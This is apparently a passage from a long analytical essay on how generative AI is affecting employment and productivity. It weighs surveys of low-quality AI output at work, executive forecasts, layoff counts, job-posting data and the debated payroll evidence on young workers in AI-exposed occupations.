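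In the same survey, 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) attributes workslop to overwork combined with vague orders to use AI, which lead employees to use it for show. People who felt competent with AI were half as likely to produce workslop. Robichaux is chief executive of BetterUp, which sells help with the management problems that the article identifies as causes.

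Some companies reward heavy AI use. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that Salesforce set minimum monthly targets for spending on AI and that a Meta employee built a dashboard where colleagues competed to use the most tokens. Their own study covers 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software development tools. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Some of the extra tokens went into research and planning that never becomes code, so they were not necessarily wasted.

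JetBrains also surveyed its employees about work they receive. Of the 299 who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads received such material more often than others. The time is broadly in line with BetterUp's figure of $186 a month, which at $40 an hour is a little over an hour a week. But JetBrains asked about all suspected AI material, good or bad, and surveyed only its own staff. It also sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to want a low number, while BetterUp has a reason to want a high one.

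Technical employees at JetBrains reported that coding agents saved them a median of 10 hours a week, far more than the time they lost to colleagues' AI material. The reported savings are less reliable than the reported losses. Developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI while working more slowly, and people probably notice time lost to someone else's bad work more readily than time lost to their own tool.

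In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) also described AI as moving work to the recipient. Some had received documents with a note asking them to verify the AI's accuracy, and one complained that such senders were "subcontracting the work to ME". These notes disclose that the output is unchecked, but the recipient still has to check it.

An unedited AI report may save its sender less time than it takes from its readers. If an analyst saves an hour by sending one to three colleagues, and each spends half an hour working out what it means, the company loses half an hour even though the analyst's output per hour has risen. The analyst has little personal reason to spend an hour editing the report, even if that would spare the readers the effort.

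A survey described by HR Dive suggests that many employees put up with workslop. Zety, which sells résumé templates, published it in February 2026. Of those surveyed, 39% called workslop completely unacceptable and corrected it, 31% called it somewhat unacceptable but tolerated it, and 30% found it at least somewhat acceptable, for example if it helped meet a deadline. About half fixed the problems themselves instead of rejecting the work, so managers may never learn about them. Zety also reports that two thirds of workers spend "up to 6 hours or more" a week on corrections, but that phrase could mean any amount of time.

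HR Dive also cites the software company Workday, which estimates that rework and poor output offset nearly 40% of the productivity gained from AI. Workday sells AI software too. If the estimate is right, an employee who appears to save five hours a week saves about three.

### What executives report and expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported that it had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. On average, they reported almost no effect on employment and a 0.29% gain in productivity.

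The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The expected cut was larger in the UK (1.4%) and the US (1.2%). In a separate survey, American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

These averages depend on how the researchers converted answers into numbers. Executives chose from five ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a cut of more than 5% as 7.5% and a smaller cut as 2.5%. About 8% of firms expected the larger cut, 18% expected the smaller one and 63% expected no effect. Those 8% account for more than half of the expected reductions, before counting any increases at other firms. If their cuts averaged 15% instead of 7.5%, the overall decline would be about 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

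The survey is better than most vendors' surveys. Central banks ran three of the four national panels, interviewers confirmed by phone the positions of executives in the US and UK panels, and the executives' one-year forecasts of sales and employment have been accurate. But executives who can predict next year's sales may not be as good at predicting the effects of a new technology over three years. They used AI themselves for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, so many may know its strengths and faults mostly from others.

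The gap between past and expected effects could mean that the effects will come soon. The share of UK firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, and the job cuts they expected over three years grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. But executives may also keep predicting effects that don't happen. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year, which should help show which explanation is right.

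A second survey found that executives reported a larger productivity gain from AI than their own answers about revenue and employment implied. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 American finance executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. The average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and reduced its staff by 0.4%, for instance, the implied gain is 1.4%. The average implied gain was 0.6%.

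Baslandze and colleagues think that the benefits take time to reach sales and that some are improvements in quality that revenue doesn't yet capture. The executives' forecast for 2026 fits this explanation, since the implied gain rises to 1.8%, matching the gain they felt in 2025. Rework could also be part of the reason. An executive can see that staff write reports faster, but the time other employees spend deciphering them is harder to see because it is spread across the company.

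Large firms in this survey expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7% in 2026, while small firms expected little change. Executives most often named office and administrative work as the kind AI would replace, and they expected the share of routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points over three years. They rated cutting labor costs well below improving efficiency as a reason for investing in AI, but they may have been reluctant to admit that cutting labor costs was a goal.

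### Counting AI layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and blamed on AI, so it depends partly on what companies choose to say.

AI can be a more flattering reason for job cuts than cost-cutting, and Commonwealth Bank's union accused the bank of using it as a cover, HR Leader reports. Announced cuts may also never happen, and a tally that included the 45 the bank announced would have to remove them later.

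The number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI seems to be a poor measure of what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become far less able to replace people in those five months. A few large announcements could explain the peak, or companies may have found a different explanation more convenient. Market and economic conditions have since overtaken AI as the most common reason given for cuts in 2026.

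Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using it to do the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs. A company that dismisses 100 marketing staff to pay for data centers might honestly attribute the layoffs to AI, even if it hasn't automated any marketing.

But the count also leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that disappear when people leave. Klarna went from 5,000 to 3,800 employees largely this way. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, UK firms that expected AI to reduce employment thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If the same split applied to Goldman's count, 208,000 layoffs would correspond to more than 600,000 lost jobs. This is only an illustration, because the split describes the plans of a small group of British firms.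 Goldman's own model, though, estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June, roughly twice the average number of announced layoffs.

Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In a recession, a company could dismiss people whose work AI had taken over a year earlier and attribute the cuts to falling sales. A count of layoffs attributed to AI could then miss AI's effect when it was largest.

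## National statistics and job advertisements for software, administrative and product roles

Counts of announced layoffs leave out jobs that employers never fill. Employment statistics and job advertisements can show some of these, because a company that stops hiring clerks posts fewer advertisements for them and eventually employs fewer. But neither source shows why hiring fell. Since 2022, American office employers have faced higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom as well as AI, and each of these could have reduced hiring.

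### Software developers

The software engineer Pallás notes in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026) that advertised openings for developers peaked before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, and SIEPR lists over-hiring during the pandemic as another likely cause of the slowdown. Higher rates especially discourage software hiring because a company pays its developers now for a product that may earn money years later. A million dollars of revenue due in five years is worth about $951,000 today at an interest rate of 1%, but only about $784,000 at 5%.

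Software openings have since partly recovered. In July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that senior roles requiring AI skills accounted for nearly all the recent gains. According to CFi.CN's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the analysis, US software postings had risen by nearly 15% since February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, compared with about 37% below in early 2025, and would have to rise by another 38% to return to it.

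This timing suggests that AI did not cause most of the original fall. Openings fell when AI tools mostly completed lines of code, and began to rise at about the time Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. But the recovery doesn't prove that agents created jobs, because companies may have finished correcting their over-hiring, and investors have put a great deal of money into AI companies that need developers.

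The growth in AI roles may also be partly due to changes in how employers word advertisements. Fortune (2026) reports that software postings on Indeed rose by 14% in the year to April 2026 and that more than 47% of them now mention AI. If there had been 1,000 postings a year earlier and 250 had mentioned AI, there would now be about 536 that mention AI and 604 that don't. AI jobs would seem to have more than doubled while ordinary ones fell by a fifth. But if 200 of the 536 were advertisements for ordinary jobs to which employers had added a line about AI tools, openings for ordinary jobs would have risen by 7%.

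Job postings are also becoming a worse guide to hiring. Revelio Labs, which builds workforce data from online professional profiles, reports in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that postings per hire have risen for six years. For example, if postings per hire rose by 10% while software postings rose by 15%, companies would have hired only about 4.5% more developers.

Employment in coding-heavy occupations has kept growing, though more slowly than before, according to a Federal Reserve study that SIEPR cites. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that employment among young developers has fallen by about 20%. Older developers must therefore account for the growth.

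### Fewer computing students

Computer science enrollment at selected US schools has also fallen since peaking in 2022, according to Revelio Labs, while workers have been earning many more AI certificates online. The enrollment estimate comes from online professional profiles, so it may be imprecise for recent students, many of whom may not have a profile yet. Enrollment peaked at about the time developer openings started to fall, so students may have been reacting to the job market as well as to AI.

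Enrollment shows what students expect from the job market, and press coverage of AI influences those expectations. There is some evidence that AI itself also affects enrollment. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, report that the shift in labor demand caused by AI has led some students at Texas universities to change what they study.

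The fall in enrollment has had little effect on the number of developers so far, because students who started four-year degrees at the 2022 peak graduated only this year. Companies may have trouble finding junior developers if demand for them recovers, but if it doesn't, the students who chose other subjects will have avoided a bad market.

### Call centers

Among administrative jobs, the decline is easiest to see in call centers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009.

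The decline began in high-income countries, around the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, call center employment used to move in step with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT's release, call center employment there stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump would probably have hurt both, so this split is better evidence of an AI effect than the global total. Other changes specific to call centers, such as more customers solving problems through an app, could also explain it.

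The 5.3% fall in employment is modest compared with the fall of about 13% that would have occurred if every call center had gained as much from AI as the one in the early customer-support study and had received no additional calls. Either many call centers use AI less effectively than that one did, or demand for their services has grown.

Outsourcing employment is still growing in the Philippines, one of the main countries where foreign companies send this work. The contact center and business process segment of the industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4%, and now employs 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also describes rapid growth in overseas call centers.

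Philippine growth is compatible with a global decline, because companies can use AI and move work abroad at the same time. If an American company closes a call center with 100 employees, hires 60 people in Manila and lets a chatbot handle the rest, employment rises by 60 in the Philippines and falls by 40 worldwide. The Philippine figure is harder to reconcile with Revelio Labs' finding for middle-income countries. It also covers business services other than call centers, which may be where the growth is, and a count built from online profiles may miss workers who don't have one. The industry association also has reason to present its members as thriving.

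J.C. Punongbayan, an economist writing in The Straits Times, points out that industry totals can't isolate AI's effect, since hiring might have been stronger without it. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan considers this partly a correction of an unrealistic goal, which would have required growth of 9.6% a year. American politicians have also proposed measures to discourage companies from moving call centers abroad, which could reduce hiring in Manila regardless of AI.

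Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of workers who leave call centers for other jobs enter technical support, customer success, or software and data, where their median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### Clerks and product staff

There is less evidence on clerks, and forecasts are easier to find than measurements. The number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks had been falling for decades before generative AI, so a decline since 2022 would suggest an effect of AI only if it were faster than before. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) forecast that office and administrative support will be one of the main groups of occupations to shrink over the next decade. They estimate that about 11 million US workers across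 all declining occupations may need to move to new ones, with a range of 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast employers automate.

There is even less evidence on product work, with few good counts of jobs or openings for product managers and designers since 2022. Openings are hard to count because "product manager" covers quite different jobs at different companies. Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings that mention AI have diverged from those that don't in marketing, management and project management, as they have in software. These figures also depend on how advertisements are worded. A company that adds "experience with AI tools" to an advertisement for a marketing manager isn't hiring for a new kind of job, and may not be hiring more marketing managers.

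The clearest measured losses in marketing copy and design are still on freelance marketplaces. Some of that work may have gone to marketing employees using AI, so the freelance figures can't substitute for the missing counts of employees.

### Fewer openings or different openings

The wording of job advertisements can also reveal changes that a count of openings misses. A company may stop hiring bookkeepers, or it may keep hiring them but no longer ask them to type in invoices. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, tried to distinguish these two changes. They sampled 9.37 million postings from more than 188 million that US employers published online between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to extract the tasks from each posting and classify them by whether AI could substantially reduce the time they take without lowering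 quality. The researchers gave each posting its own exposure score, whereas most studies give one score to a whole occupation.

The average exposure of all openings can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs relative to others or because the advertised jobs involve fewer exposed tasks. Let *s* be a job category's share of openings and *e* its average exposure. The change in the overall average is

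Σ(Δ*s* × *e*) + Σ(*s* × Δ*e*) + Σ(Δ*s* × Δ*e*)

with *s* and *e* at their starting values. The first sum is what Wang and colleagues call hiring reallocation, the second is job redesign and the third is the interaction between them.

Suppose half of all openings are for bookkeepers, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2, so the average is 0.4. Later, 40% are for bookkeepers and 60% for nurses, and the bookkeepers' exposure has fallen to 0.5 because employers have dropped some routine tasks. The average is now 0.32. Reallocation toward nurses alone would have lowered it by 0.04, and redesign of the bookkeeping jobs alone by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.08 rather than 0.09, because the redesign applies to a smaller share of openings.

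From the third quarter of 2023, reallocation of postings between occupations explained 52% of the actual decline in exposure, redesign of jobs within occupations 39.5%, and the interaction of the two 8.5%. Reallocation accounted for about 71% of the change among senior postings, while junior postings changed in all three ways. A beginner may therefore find fewer openings in some fields and different tasks in the jobs that remain. Studies that give each occupation a fixed score miss a large part of how employers have adjusted.

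The 52% is a share of the decline in average exposure, not a share of jobs eliminated by AI. The same reallocation would appear if openings for bookkeepers had held steady while openings for nurses grew, and higher interest rates could also cause it. Wang and colleagues found that average exposure had stopped rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and that it partly recovered after 2023. Employers may also change what they write in an advertisement without changing the job. The postings end in June 2025, so the data exclude most of the recovery in software hiring.

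Researchers at two regional Federal Reserve banks used job postings from the same company, Lightcast, but disagree about whether AI reduced openings for exposed jobs. Dodini and Smith compared Texas occupations within the same industry, measuring exposure by how people actually use Claude. By early 2025, openings had fallen by about 8% more in occupations where AI could automate 10 percentage points more of the tasks. At the New York Fed, Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, found little sign of a distinct decline caused by AI, although overall hiring had slowed.

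Location probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Dodini and Smith got similar results for the whole country. The two teams may have measured exposure differently, and comparing within industries removes the effect of events such as a slump in the technology sector. The period studied also matters. Indeed Hiring Lab said in mid-2026 that the relationship between exposure and postings appeared to be switching from job destruction to job creation, so a study that includes more of 2026 should find a weaker negative effect.

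### The missing white-collar jobs

The US has an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, and the growth path of 2005 to 2019 would have led to about 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

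Most of the shortfall consists of jobs that employers never created. If the pre-pandemic path rises by 1% a year, it stood at about 32.3 million in April 2023, some 300,000 below actual white-collar employment of about 32.6 million. That gap fits the idea that employers over-hired. Since then, employment has fallen by 700,000, and employers have not created the 1.1 million jobs that growth along the path would have added.

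The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the path projected for white-collar employment without AI. The researchers projected it about seven years beyond 2019, so a small change in the growth rate makes a large difference by 2026. If employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than projected, perhaps because the population is aging, the shortfall would be about 400,000. If it would have grown two thirds of a point more slowly, there would be no shortfall. The shortfall could also have been larger, because the researchers' path includes the recession of 2008 and 2009, and one that began at the bottom of that recession would probably have been steeper.

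Even if 1.5 million is the right number, it doesn't measure how many jobs AI prevented. According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. The report also has a more specific sign of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. The difference is small, since an average share of 20% would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

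### Why totals can hide large effects

In October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against large job losses across the economy so far, but it can't rule out serious harm to a small group of workers.

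A large fall in employment among young workers may barely change the national unemployment rate. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). If there were 2 million of these workers at the start, in a national workforce of 160 million, they would have lost 220,000 jobs, or 0.14% of the total, at about 5,000 a month. If half of those people found other work and the other half kept looking, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.07 percentage points. Statisticians publish the rate to one decimal place, and it often moves by more than 0.07 points for other reasons.

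Job gains elsewhere can also cancel the loss. If the same occupations employed 11 million older workers and that number grew by 2%, the 220,000 added jobs would leave the total unchanged. Gains and losses may also be offsetting each other among companies. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey say AI has affected their employment, and that gains and losses are equally common among them.

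The 8% fall in Texas job openings applies to a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of automatable tasks. That is a large difference, because only about 4% of the tasks in a typical posting were automatable by this measure. Across all online postings in Texas, Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced openings by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. These estimates assume that AI didn't affect openings in unexposed jobs. If some employers hired more electricians because of AI, for example, the total effect would be smaller.

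### Productivity

If AI is making much of the workforce more productive, output per hour should eventually grow faster. SIEPR warns that the gains measured in experiments may not show up in national statistics yet. The tasks that AI can profitably speed up may be a small part of the economy, and a firm's measured productivity can fall at first while it diverts staff and money to reorganizing. American companies invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s.

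Even where AI can do much of the work, the remaining tasks may limit the gain. EconoTimes reports that the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in a November 2026 essay that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work. The council had about 35 staff when he ran it. But he considers meetings, testimony and persuading policymakers less exposed to automation than analysis and writing. In the weak-link model, these less exposed tasks would limit how much more the council could achieve.

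Useful tools can have little visible effect on national figures. Suppose AI users work a quarter of all hours and AI saves them 5% of their time. If they turn all the saved time into additional output, national output per hour rises by about 1.3%, or just over 0.4 percentage points a year if spread over three years. If correcting AI's mistakes uses up 40% of the gain, as Workday estimated, about a quarter of a point a year remains, which ordinary changes in productivity growth could hide.

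## Young workers in exposed occupations: payroll evidence and its critics

Payroll records can show losses among beginners that don't appear in national totals. The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. It estimates that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the revision a year later responds to many of its critics.

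### Where the 19% comes from

ADP runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because a firm that joined ADP midway would look like a burst of hiring. They also left out part-time workers, leaving a sample of 3.5 to 5 million people a month. About 30% of the records had no job title, so where possible they used the same worker's title from another month.

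The payroll study ranked occupations by the middle exposure measure from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into fifths. For workers of all ages combined, exposure made little difference to employment. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and by 6% in the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three, a relative decline of about 19% for the exposed occupations. Older workers show no such gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

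Nearly half of the gap in young workers' employment growth between more and less exposed occupations comes from growth in the less exposed ones. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group at the start, and their decline alone would have cut the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in the other occupations offset about 4 points of that, so the total fell by only 1.9%.

Earlier versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave headline figures of 13% in August 2025 and 16% in November. Those came from a regression that compares occupations within the same firm in the same month. If a software company cuts hiring across all jobs, the regression leaves out that overall cut and measures only whether exposed jobs shrank more than the company's other jobs. The current figure of 19% uses a different measure, so it isn't directly comparable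 with the earlier two. On the current measure, the gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

The regression has also become less reliable. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% to about 5% under the first version's sample restrictions, and it is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth grew from about 10% to 12%. With looser restrictions, the declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are significant. The researchers prefer the 19% figure because it requires no modeling choices. But it also includes the effects of anything unrelated to AI that hit particular firms, which the regression was meant to remove.

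### Hiring, automation and pay

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Since 2022, hiring and departures have fallen for every age group, and departures fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations as among those in the least exposed fifth. If firms were dismissing young workers and replacing them with AI, departures should have risen.

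The number of young workers in an occupation can fall quickly without dismissals. Suppose firms employ 100 people aged 22 to 25 in an occupation, and each year 25% of them turn 26 and another 15% leave. The firms have to hire 40 young people a year to keep the group at 100. If they hire only 36, the group falls to about 92 in three years and eventually to 90.

This also means that a general hiring slowdown would hurt the young most, with or without AI. It might especially hurt those in exposed occupations, because more of these jobs require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

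Their evidence that AI is the cause comes mainly from how people use it. They measured this using the shares of automation and complementary use that Anthropic's Economic Index gives for each occupation. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation use had about 10% less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, 4% less among 26- to 30-year-olds, and almost no difference among workers over 40. Complementary use had no significant relationship with young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49, each standard deviation was associated with about 2.4% higher growth. Newer Claude data gave similar results.

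Interest rates or a weak economy would not obviously produce this pattern. But the index records what Claude's users do, and some of them don't work in the occupation they ask about. Jobs made up of easily automated tasks may also be easy to send abroad.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19% for the most exposed fifth. This is consistent with an AI effect, but those states may differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on the technology industry.

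Some theories of entry-level work predict that AI replaces codified, or textbook, knowledge first. To test this, the researchers had a language model rate how much 7,514 job titles rely on codified and on tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those with more tacit knowledge. Only the result for experienced workers held after the researchers accounted for the share of workers with a degree.

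Base pay trends differed little by exposure to AI, and starting pay for young hires showed no obvious relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay rose somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. ADP's figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. Employers are also slow to cut salaries, so pay may respond later.

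Other researchers find wage effects, but in both directions. In *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín (2025) conclude from differences in occupational exposure that AI is lowering wages. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, cite an American study that found small wage gains. In their own data, graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work faster after ChatGPT's release and started on higher pay if they entered highly exposed occupations. Revelio Labs estimated the salaries, and the researchers could not check them against actual pay.

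### Trouble before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues' main objection is about timing. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that someone in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits. Office and computer workers normally face a much lower risk than construction workers. In early 2022, months before ChatGPT, the gap began to shrink sharply, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. In the most exposed occupations, the risk leveled off after ChatGPT's release, when an AI effect should have grown. GitHub Copilot was already on sale in mid-2022, but a coding assistant can't explain a similar rise in risk among office and legal staff.

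Benefit records miss graduates who have never had a job, so the researchers also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released.

The benefit records are consistent with the ADP study, which also found no rise in departures from exposed jobs. The LinkedIn evidence is the stronger objection because it measures entry into jobs, where the ADP study places the problem.

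In ADP's records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose during the pandemic relative to the least exposed fifth, reaching about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. Relative employment had returned to that level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the decline should have stopped in late 2022 if it were only the end of a pandemic boom.

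That is a good reply to the claim that the gap is a correction of over-hiring, but it doesn't rule out another lasting cause that began around the same time. The researchers themselves name disrupted schooling and remote work as possible causes.

### Interest rates and remote work

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going away’* that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates for the fall in employment among young workers. Frank and colleagues found that the gap in unemployment risk between exposed and unexposed occupations followed the federal funds rate. ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect when they left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer significant once they included them.

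Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead tested whether occupations that are more sensitive to interest rates lost more young workers. Those occupations, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, with and without adjustments for other occupational characteristics.

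| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the result of this test, but the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things. It may miss how higher rates affected software companies and other office employers. The reply based on timing is more convincing. Since 2022, interest rates have peaked and fallen while the gap has kept widening, so rates better explain the start of the decline than the past year or two.

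Remote work is harder to separate from AI exposure because many jobs have both. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that the relationship between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires, and remote work did not. They defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role, which may explain part of the disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap among young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, where it is difficult to attribute to remote work.

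Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the results. With five other measures of exposure, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13%.

### The effect of degrees

Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree weakens the result most. In the table, this adjustment cuts the gap by about half in the longer sample and by more than two thirds in the shorter one.

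An occupation's exposure to AI is hard to separate from its share of graduates, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Comparing the most and least exposed jobs therefore partly means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. If employers wanted fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because students learned less during the pandemic, AI would still appear to be reducing employment in exposed occupations.

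Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI could be harming young workers through education, since language models are good at what schools teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect they want to measure. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, from about 9 to 18 points in the longer sample.

The payroll results differ between occupations with many graduates and those with few. Where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers has fallen overall, with little difference by exposure to AI. That looks more like a general problem for young graduates than an effect of AI. Where fewer than 30% have a degree, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and this split extends to workers up to age 30. This is better evidence for an effect of AI, but many exposed jobs that don't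 need a degree are clerical, and some of those, such as bookkeeping, were declining long before ChatGPT.

### Smaller gaps outside ADP

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024 than in the ADP payroll data. In the survey, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1. The comparable fall in the ADP data was 13.2 points.

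The two sources give similar results for private office work. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's data. They differ most on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows the most exposed young workers 24 points ahead of the least exposed, while ADP's data show them 7 points behind.

Those three sectors employ 24% of young workers nationally but only 16% of those in the ADP sample, where professional services, information and finance are overrepresented. If young people who would once have joined a bank now take office jobs at a hospital or a city government, ADP's figures would include most of the loss and little of the gain. Part of the difference may also come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey for 2024. In the unweighted responses, the national gap is 4.7 points, still about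 a third of ADP's.

Government employment records add to the evidence. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a 12.4% decline in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries, as Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to interest rates. In another paper, Meng and Chen found similar relative declines among exposed young workers during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. Beginners in exposed occupations may simply be the first to suffer when firms stop hiring, although this time the economy has kept growing.

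### What a finding of no effect leaves possible

Unlike the ADP study, most studies that compare occupations by exposure to AI find no clear decline in employment. This may mean that AI has had no effect, or that the data are too noisy to show one. Meng and Chen calculated how large an effect would still be consistent with these results.

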